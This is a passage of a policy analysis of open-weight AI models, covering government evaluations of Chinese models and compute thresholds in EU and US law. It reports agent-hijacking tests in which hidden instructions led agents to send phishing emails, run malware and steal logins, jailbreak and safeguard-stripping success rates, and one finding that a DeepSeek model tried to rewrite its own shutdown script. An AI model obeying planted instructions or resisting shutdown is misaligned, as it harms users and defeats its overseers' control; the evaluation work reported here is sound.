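Filtering data before pre-training takes far less compute than producing a filtered version of the model later. The compute a filter needs depends on how much text it reads, not on the size of the model being trained. If the *Deep Ignorance* classifier had checked the 18 trillion tokens used for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same way, it would have needed about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.2% of the model's pre-training compute. A company that later wanted a filtered version would have to repeat the whole pre-training run.

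Everyone who builds on a model therefore inherits the original developer's decision about filtering the training data. Good filtering benefits even people who adapt the model carelessly, because harmless fine-tuning is unlikely to restore the missing knowledge. No one adapting a model can fully make up for poor filtering, and they have little chance of choosing a well-filtered model because they usually cannot tell how well a developer filtered the data.

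Someone who wants to misuse a model will look for an unfiltered base model. Publishing a filtered model therefore reduces the risk of misuse only if no unfiltered model of similar ability is available. Unfiltered models that are already public remain an option until newer models make them obsolete.

A cap on training compute could make this worse. Fewer developers would pre-train large models, so each one's choice about filtering would affect more derivatives. Replacing an unfiltered base model with a filtered one would also use scarce training compute without making the model more capable. Developers who adapt these models might therefore use older, unfiltered ones for longer.

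## Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

Companies that build on an open-weight model can rarely see how its developer filtered the training data, so they depend on tests of the finished model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published several evaluations of Chinese open-weight models since 2025. AISI, its British counterpart, has tested some of the same models for hacking ability. Both institutes test the developer's released version, but many people use modified versions with other tools and larger inference budgets.

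### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. CAISI later published many of the scores beside those of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested that November. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

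| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
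| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

V3.1 trailed the best American model on all five, by 30 points or more on the hacking tests. It also did worse on hacking than gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, but better on everything else. The gpt-oss results are more useful to a company choosing a model to download, because nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-5.

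The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

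Hijacking mainly threatens people who use a model honestly, so testing the released version makes sense. The jailbreak result is less informative about deliberate misuse, because someone with the weights can train the refusals away instead of using a jailbreak, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has an interest in the outcome because it also writes the chip controls. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence". When CAISI published the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The first claim overstates the science results, in which DeepSeek's V3.1 narrowly beat Opus 4.

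CAISI's later work gives some reason to trust its measurements anyway. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less to use than V3.1 at similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

### Evaluations in 2026

| Model | Published | Areas tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May | General ability, cost | About 8 months behind the best American models |
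| Z.AI's GLM-5.2 | July | General ability, hacking, hijacking, refusals | Similar to GPT-5.2, released 6 months earlier |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July | Hacking | Better than GLM-5.2, well behind the best American models |
| Z.AI's GLM-5.3 | September | Hacking | The strongest open-weight model at hacking so far |

To estimate V4's lag, CAISI gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fitted them to the results with this formula for the probability of success:

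p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then rescaled ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that were not public. But a single ability score doesn't show large differences between subjects. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of mathematics problems, but V4 solved less than half as many hacking challenges as GPT-5.5.

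CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of the four. GLM-5.2 scored within nine points of the best American models on both science benchmarks. It was much further behind on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how powerful an attack it can build. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

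GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against a system that searched for new attacks, though not as long as closed American models.

The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without a stated malicious purpose. A model's responses to openly malicious requests are therefore a poor guide to whether it will help with the same work when it is presented as a technical task.

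CAISI tested refusals in the American models with their companies' filters on, and in GLM-5.2 without any filters. The comparison is fair for a company deciding whether to host GLM-5.2 itself or pay for Claude, but it doesn't show how well each developer trained its model to refuse. Filters can matter a lot. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, saw a DeepSeek model try to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

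The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. K3 did complete AISI's simulated 20-hour attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The simulation has no defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alerts, so this success doesn't mean that K3 could break into a well-defended company.

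Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI's assessment followed on 17 September. In their own tests for Anthropic, simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but Irregular, a private evaluator, also found the model capable. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model.

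### What one evaluation covers

CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 was unusually thorough, but it covered only a small part of what people can do with the model:

| | What CAISI tested | What else people can use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Z.AI's 8-bit version, with its refusals intact | Fine-tuned, merged or further compressed versions, including ones that never refuse |
| Tools | A standard agent loop | Specialised attack software, web search, other models |
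| Inference | Up to 1 million weighted tokens or 300 messages per agent task | As much as they can afford |
| Timing | The first three weeks after release | Any later date, with better methods |

**Tools.** The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, says that an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese program for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. Testing the model in a standard agent loop would not show what it can do with that program.

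CAISI's inference budgets are larger than they look because its weighted count treats each token the model rereads as only 2% of a token it writes. An agent constantly rereads its earlier steps, so a million weighted tokens could cover nearly 50 million ordinary ones. AISI's budget of 100 million tokens is therefore at least twice as large as CAISI's, but probably far less than 100 times as large.

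A larger token budget also doesn't necessarily change how far behind a model appears. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and V4 trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On the paper's shorter tasks, each of the two open models matched the same closed models with a limit of 2.5 million tokens as with 50 million. A test with a small budget can therefore estimate a model's lag reasonably well while underestimating the harm the model could do.

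**Derivatives.** The evaluations described here covered eight Chinese models. Suppose that a tenth of the 200,000 or more text-generation models that Hugging Face hosted in July 2025 came from Chinese ones:

- Versions in circulation: 20,000
- Share tested: 8 / 20,000 = 0.04%, or one in 2,500
- Combinations, if people run each version with three sets of tools at three budgets: 180,000

This count exaggerates the problem because most of these versions have few users. If 500 versions accounted for nearly all use, the eight tested models would equal 1.6% of that number.

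Some test results for an original model also apply to its derivatives. Light fine-tuning rarely makes a model much better at hacking, so the original's capability score remains a useful guide. Refusal scores do not carry over, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Neither score is reliable for a derivative that had far more additional training, such as Cursor's Composer 2. If limits on training compute lead more developers to adapt existing models, evaluators will have more derivatives and fewer new original models to assess.

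### Whether small models need testing

Puri (2026) argues in *Small models, big threats* that evaluators with limited money would miss a lot of harm if they skipped small models. Puri, a researcher at the policy research organisation RAND, collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open models. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. That was a fairly demanding score, since the best model on the list scored only 52%.

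Puri then estimated how much compute criminals or propagandists would need for campaigns based on real cases, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The campaigns included disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes. Most would run on one older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple computer, neither of which the United States restricts. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would meet even the highest estimates.

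A campaign around the Brexit referendum involved 50,000 to 100,000 social media posts. Generating 100,000 posts of 50 tokens each with a 30-billion-parameter model would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or roughly eight hours on a chip that sustains 10^13 FLOP per second.

This shows that the campaigns would be cheap, but it doesn't show that they would work. Puri assumes that models of this size are good enough and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved it. The best support is an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which Puri cites. In it, models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote more persuasive political messages than a human control group. The evidence on phishing comes from Claude 3.5, which isn't an open-weight model.

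Model size is also becoming a worse guide to hacking ability. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion for its successor. GLM-5.3 is better at hacking with less than half the parameters. If Puri's tenfold annual reduction in model size also applied to hacking, a 32-billion-parameter model could match GLM-5.3 within a year. Stored at four bits per parameter, it would take up 16 gigabytes, small enough for a good laptop. The trend may be slower for hacking, since Puri measured it on general benchmarks.

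Small size is therefore a reason to test a model later or less thoroughly, but not to skip it permanently. Evaluators could run a short test on every popular small model and follow up only on those that score unusually well for their size. For fraud and disinformation, further testing would add little, because capable models are already public. Puri's suggestions for countering them include detection tools and teaching people to recognise AI-generated deception.

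### Better tests and their costs

A tester could use worst-case fine-tuning, which means removing a model's refusals and then training it to be as dangerous as possible. As of early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Removing a model's refusals is cheap enough to do for every test. Casper and colleagues think that even attacks lasting thousands of training steps may cost only tens of dollars, while the House committees estimate that stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. This probably made little difference to the model's ExploitBench score, since it didn't refuse those tasks, but it could matter more in biology.

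Testing a model by training it to be more dangerous costs much more. If CAISI matched the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker, testing five models this way would cost at least $5 million a year in compute. Developers are better placed to run these tests because they already have the training software and can still decide not to publish the model.

DeepSeek has now promised part of this. ChinaTechNews reports that under a policy published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek will retest each model without its external filters before releasing the weights. It will also compare the model with the strongest open and closed models on hacking, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. A model that matches or beats the best open model in any of these areas needs approval from an ethics committee. If it reaches the level of the best closed models, DeepSeek must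 also document a safety margin below its critical thresholds.

This is an improvement on testing after release, but removing external filters is a much weaker test than worst-case fine-tuning, because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Comparing each model with existing ones can also let danger build up over successive releases, as OpenAI's researchers warned. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analysis for the most capable models.

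**Earlier testing.** The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). A fast assessment would help companies decide whether to use a model, but people can download and copy the weights within hours. A delay like Z.AI's is more useful because testers can find problems while the developer can still fix them. The developer loses two weeks and has to trust the testers. An American agency can't impose such a delay on a Chinese company, so it would have to be voluntary or required by Beijing.

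**Curves over inference budgets.** Evaluators could report how a model's score rises with its token budget, as AISI already does for its simulated network attack. This needs no extra runs, because one long run shows the model's progress at every smaller budget. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4. A budget of 100 million tokens for each of the 285 challenges in CAISI's main hacking benchmark would therefore cost at most about $13,000 per round with GLM-5.2. CAISI could easily afford this, though its costs may differ when it runs the models on its own servers.

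**Sampling derivatives.** Hugging Face could identify the most popular derivatives from its download counts, and government institutes or universities could test them. Ten long hacking runs on each of 100 derivatives would cost $46,000 at GLM-5.2's price, and refusal tests would cost far less.

A random sample could show how common a problem is. If none of 300 randomly chosen derivatives had a particular dangerous ability, researchers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all derivatives had it. Among 20,000 derivatives, nearly 200 could still have it. An attacker will look for those, so testers should also seek out models advertised as uncensored. Private derivatives such as Composer are harder to include, because only their owners can supply the weights.

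**Retesting.** Scores go out of date as people find better prompts, tools and training methods. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 would have been 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.AI supplied. The institutes could rerun their tests once a year on models still in use. Ten runs of AISI's network attack on each of eight models would cost less than $4,000 at GLM-5.2's price, although staff time would cost much more. Open weights make retesting easy, because the developer can't change or withdraw the testers' copy. It can't withdraw anyone else's copy either, so if a retest reveals a new danger, the main response left is to warn potential targets and help them strengthen their defences.

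## Compute thresholds in European and American law

Government institutes choose which models to test, but the European Union also obliges some developers to test their own. It identifies those developers mainly by how much training compute they used. California and New York use compute thresholds too. All these laws rely on a rough link between the compute that went into a model and what the model can do. Distillation and fine-tuning weaken that link, so how well these laws work depends heavily on whether they also count the compute other people used.

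### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, interprets them:

| Training compute | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | General-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
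| Over 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose "systemic risk" | All of the above, plus safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

Neither threshold is absolute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also assign systemic risk to a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it falls short of the most advanced models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

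Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, lists two new bans and delays of 12 to 16 months for "high-risk" AI systems, but finds that the EU did not roll back any rules already in force. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so they should be unaffected.

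A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the "provider" of the new version, with duties of its own, only if the change is significant. As a guide, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would be stricter on people who modify large models. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute has to use a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not.

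Above the limit, the modifier must document only its own changes and data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must also test it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use this much compute.

A company can also become a provider without modifying the model. If the original developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU takes on the provider's duties. A European start-up that uses a Chinese open-weight model should therefore check whether the licence excludes the EU.

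The Commission counts compute differently for the two tests. For the one-third test on an ordinary model, a modifier counts the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For the 10^25 threshold, a developer counts nearly everything that improved the model:

- **Counted:** pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; the training of any existing weights the developer started from; and the generation of private synthetic data, including answers it threw away.
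- **Left out:** the training of a teacher model; the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible; safety tests; and research that improved the model only through what people learned from it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. So a model fine-tuned from one above 10^26 is also above it, however little compute the fine-tuning took.

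The law's requirements also depend on company size. A "large frontier developer" had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. These developers must publish a safety framework (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*).

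New York's RAISE Act targets the same few companies. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of these, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The European and Californian thresholds don't take into account the size of the model that another was distilled from. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including a revenue test, so the distillation clause may matter more as an example for other lawmakers than in New York itself.

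### Three developers and one base model

Suppose three companies adapt Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. One company distils R1 into it, as DeepSeek did, using about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The other two use reinforcement learning. One of them spends more money on it than the base model cost, while the other uses more FLOP than pre-training took.

The same spending can buy far less compute in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. At DeepSeek's prices, pre-training the base model would cost about $5.7 million. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning did roughly a sixteenth as much arithmetic per chip hour as its pre-training, so spending $6 million on it yields only about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Using 4 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning would cost about $100 million.

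| | Distillation | Reinforcement learning for $6 million | Reinforcement learning for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10^21 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Share of the base's compute | 0.04% | 7% | 114% |
| Total with the base (FLOP) | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| Provider of the new version in the EU? | No | No | Yes |
| Presumed systemic risk in the EU? | No | No | No |
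| Above 10^26 in California or New York? | No | No | No |

In the distillation case, the company has no obligations as a provider in the EU. The one-third limit is nearly 800 times its training compute, and the fallback limit, which would apply if it did not know how much compute Alibaba had used, is 22 times its training compute. If Alibaba supplies the original model in the EU, it must have a copyright policy and provide a training-data summary. It must also provide documentation unless the licence qualifies for the open-source exemption. Because Alibaba released the model before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply.

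A company that spends $6 million on reinforcement learning doesn't have a provider's obligations either, although it spent more than the base model cost. It would have to spend about $30 million to become a provider.

If the company spends $100 million on reinforcement learning, it becomes a provider. It must then document its changes, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the data it added and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. If it publishes the weights under an open-source licence, it needs only the copyright policy and the summary. None of these duties requires it to test the model for safety. The EU would presume systemic risk only if the company added 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the compute used to train the base model.

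The same problem with units makes it hard to say which EU rules apply to Cursor. If the compute shares it has given are in FLOP, Composer 2 took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total and Composer 2.5 about 1.9 × 10^25, so the EU would presume that both pose systemic risk. If the shares are in chip hours, and Cursor's training was as slow as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, Cursor added only about 19% of the base model's compute for Composer 2 and 36% for Composer 2.5. It would then have no obligations as a provider for the first model and only paperwork for the second. The true figures are probably in between, because Cursor also did some ordinary pre-training, which uses chips more efficiently.

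### Counting smaller amounts of fine-tuning

An American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed including fine-tuning whenever it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, either in a single round or in total. This limit was lower than the Commission's.

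They derived the 15% from data on how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as pre-training grows. The loss is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Measured losses vary by about 1%, so they looked for a fall of 2%, which would be too large to be chance. If x is the extra compute as a fraction of the original:

(1 + x)^−0.15 = 0.98, so x = 0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 0.144

This is a sensible estimate for more training of the same kind, but a poor one for distillation. DeepSeek's student model became far better at mathematics with 0.04% of the compute used to train its base model, about 350 times less than the proposed 15% limit. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that small amounts of fine-tuning can sometimes add important abilities, but they also wanted to exempt the many people who fine-tune models on a small budget. A limit low enough to cover the student would cover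 most of those people too. Of the three companies adapting Qwen, only the one that spent $100 million on reinforcement learning would exceed the proposed limit.

They proposed two separate remedies for distillation and other ways of reusing a model. One is to regulate a student model whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold. The other is to lower the threshold by as much as the method reduces training compute, which they put at up to about tenfold. A tenfold reduction would set the European threshold for a distilled model at 10^24 FLOP.

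The first remedy would not cover DeepSeek's student, because its teachers took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the existing European threshold. But the student's training compute is above 10^24 FLOP when its base model is included, so under the second remedy, someone who spent $2,000 on training the student would have to run the same safety tests as a leading developer.

Tenfold is also a high estimate. Some of the evidence for it measures how much smaller a student model is than its teacher, not how much compute distillation saves at equal ability. In one direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Epoch AI's more recent guess was also below tenfold.

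### Leaving out the teacher

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that developers should count all the compute a project used, including the compute used to train a teacher model. Otherwise a company could put most of its compute into the teacher and report only what it used to train the student model.

The European method leaves room for this. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and never releases it. The teacher uses 200 billion parameters per token and writes 2 trillion tokens for a student with 50 billion parameters, which trains on 10 trillion tokens in all:

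- Training the student: 6 × 50 billion × 10 trillion = 3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Generating its data: 2 × 200 billion × 2 trillion = 8 × 10^23 FLOP
- Total that counts: 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The student model's compute total is well below 10^25 FLOP, although the whole project used more than five times that amount. The company could reduce the student's total further by publishing the synthetic data, but its competitors could then train on it too.

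The European Commission may have other ways to regulate such a company. It treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product it sells, and a teacher model might qualify. It also regards a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to say where a model begins and ends. It is unclear how this fits with leaving out the teacher's compute, and a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could exploit the uncertainty.

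DeepSeek is a weaker example of the loophole than Casper and colleagues suggest. They point out that V3's reported cost of under $6 million excludes the cost of training R1, which served as a teacher in V3's later training. DeepSeek has since reported that R1's own training cost $294,000, about 5% of V3's figure. It cost so little because R1 started from V3's weights. The omission would matter far more if the teacher were a large model that shared no training with its student.

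Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind models and data that a developer gets free from others, because nobody can reliably trace it and everyone else has access to the same resources. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then leaving it out of the count, they suggest still counting anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months.

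Depending on the method, the count for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student varies by a factor of more than 2,000:

| Method | What counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| EU, one-third test | Training the student | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| EU, 10^25 threshold | Training the base and the student, generating private data | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| California | Training the base and the student | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Casper and colleagues, if DeepSeek makes the student | Training the teacher and the student, generating data | 3.3 × 10^24 |
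| Casper and colleagues, if an outsider downloads R1 and makes it | Training the student, generating data | 1.8 × 10^21 |

Counting the teacher model closes the loophole for a company that distils its own models, but does little about a company that distils a competitor's. Casper and colleagues would count what a developer buys, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would report the compute used to generate them, but apparently not the compute used to train Claude. Pistillo and Villalobos's first remedy would cover that company, because the teacher's size alone would be enough. But a company that obtained the answers through fake accounts is unlikely to name its teacher, and a regulator would struggle to prove the connection.

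### Whether inference breaks the thresholds

These disputes are about how to count training compute. A more basic objection is that developers can raise a model's performance after training by using more inference, which no threshold includes. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi cites R1 as a real example. Training it took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This shows that a model below the threshold can rival a leading one, but it doesn't show that inference was the reason. R1 also benefited from efficient pre-training and reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute.

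Ruiloba Portilla defends the thresholds in a study for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose proposed treaty relies on them. The views are Ruiloba Portilla's own. In the benchmark data, models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. Extra inference also stops helping at some point, so the best performance still required a lot of both training compute and inference.

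The two sides roughly agree on the exchange rate between inference and training compute, but they disagree about whether a model can keep improving as inference grows 10,000-fold, as in Ord's example. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each one of training, that increase would replace 4 / 1.4 ≈ 2.9 orders of magnitude of training compute, close to the three Ord gives. The plateaus Ruiloba Portilla reports suggest that models usually can't keep improving that far, but the data are thin, come mostly from science and mathematics, and leave out repeated attempts at the same problem, which are especially useful for hacking.

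Ord does not want to abandon the thresholds either, since heavily trained models also benefit from inference and are still likely to be the most capable. This is a good reason to keep testing models above a threshold, but it doesn't show that models below it are safe. Someone who wants to misuse a model only needs one that is good enough for the task, even if better ones exist.

Ruiloba Portilla is more worried that developers will repeatedly train models on the results of extra inference, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, but we can't tell from the data whether any are doing so. The European method would at least count most of the compute. If a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token wrote a trillion tokens of private data each round, generation alone would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the threshold.

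There are several proposals for including inference at deployment. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually high inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. They illustrate this with a 10^24 FLOP model whose inference rises from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP, which they treat as equivalent to 100 times more training. (They call the increase three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

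The conversion would greatly increase the compute counted for ordinary reasoning models. R1 wrote about 12 times as much text per mathematics problem as GPT-4o. By the rule of thumb from Ord's earlier analysis, that is equivalent to about six times as much pre-training. If the 32-billion-parameter student reasons at similar length, it would count as about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold. It is also unclear who would be responsible, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with more inference compute than its developer tried.

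Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models that developers have trained to use a lot of inference. This would be easier to apply because it depends on what the developer did, not on what users do later. But it would also cover DeepSeek's student, and Ord concedes that it would blur the clear line that makes thresholds practical.

Caparelli Piochi instead proposes that developers run their safety tests at the largest inference budget they offer. The code of practice for the EU's higher level of duty already requires developers to take inference into account, as Ord notes, but it doesn't bind those below the threshold. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that testing at the largest budget doesn't cover distillation, since a student model can gain its teacher's abilities without extra inference, and proposes that developers also disclose where their models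 came from.

### Capability, company size and spending

A law could regulate models by their capabilities instead of their training compute. Ord notes that the EU could do this under the existing Act, using the Commission's power to assign systemic risk, but that California could not under SB 53. A capability test would treat a distilled model and one trained from scratch alike if they were equally dangerous. But testers need a finished model to examine, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training begins. Test results also depend on the testers' tools, inference budget and fine-tuning.

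The EU's definition of capability may also miss dangerous distilled models, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones. The European Commission expects that standard to rise as those models improve. A student model that is always six months behind its teacher might never meet the standard, even after it can help with a serious attack. A fixed standard, such as completing a particular simulated attack, would fit this risk better.

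Regulating companies by size is simpler. A regulator can check revenue from a company's accounts, and duties that apply to the whole company can cover a teacher model it never releases. Ord sees this coverage as an argument for the approach, because developers may increasingly use their best models only internally. Large companies can also afford the tests. But a $500 million revenue threshold excludes most universities and start-ups, including well-funded start-ups with few customers. If scarce compute shifts development towards small companies that adapt open-weight models, a size threshold will miss more of it.

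Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would be enough to trigger a duty. Spending is sometimes harder to hide than FLOP. A developer that buys answers from a competitor may not know how much compute was used to produce them, but it has a bill for them. Data written by people can cost a lot and require no compute. A cost threshold would also capture a company that spends $6 million on slow reinforcement learning but uses few FLOP.

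SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would also have covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations for more than $10 million. Requiring both thresholds would have protected small developers from being regulated on the basis of one crude measure, but it would also have let a company avoid regulation by staying below either one.

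Spending thresholds become less strict as computing gets cheaper, and all of these are far above the $2,000 cost of training DeepSeek's student model. A threshold low enough to include that model would also cover thousands of hobbyists whom no regulator could supervise. For projects this small, a law can do more by requiring the few companies that make the base and teacher models to filter their training data and run worst-case tests before release.

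## Proposals to cap training or capability

European and American laws impose duties on developers that carry out large training runs but do not forbid the runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a treaty that would forbid them. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how capable models become. A developer that reaches either limit will look for other ways to improve its models, so the value of both proposals depends on how much those other methods can improve models.

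### The treaty

Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to keep anyone from building AI far more capable than people before researchers know how to make it safe. Their treaty would set these rules in every country that joined:

- No pre-training above 10^24 FLOP
- No post-training (fine-tuning or reinforcement learning) above 10^23 FLOP
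- Monitoring of permitted training runs above 10^22 FLOP
- Registration and monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s
- Restrictions on research into better algorithms

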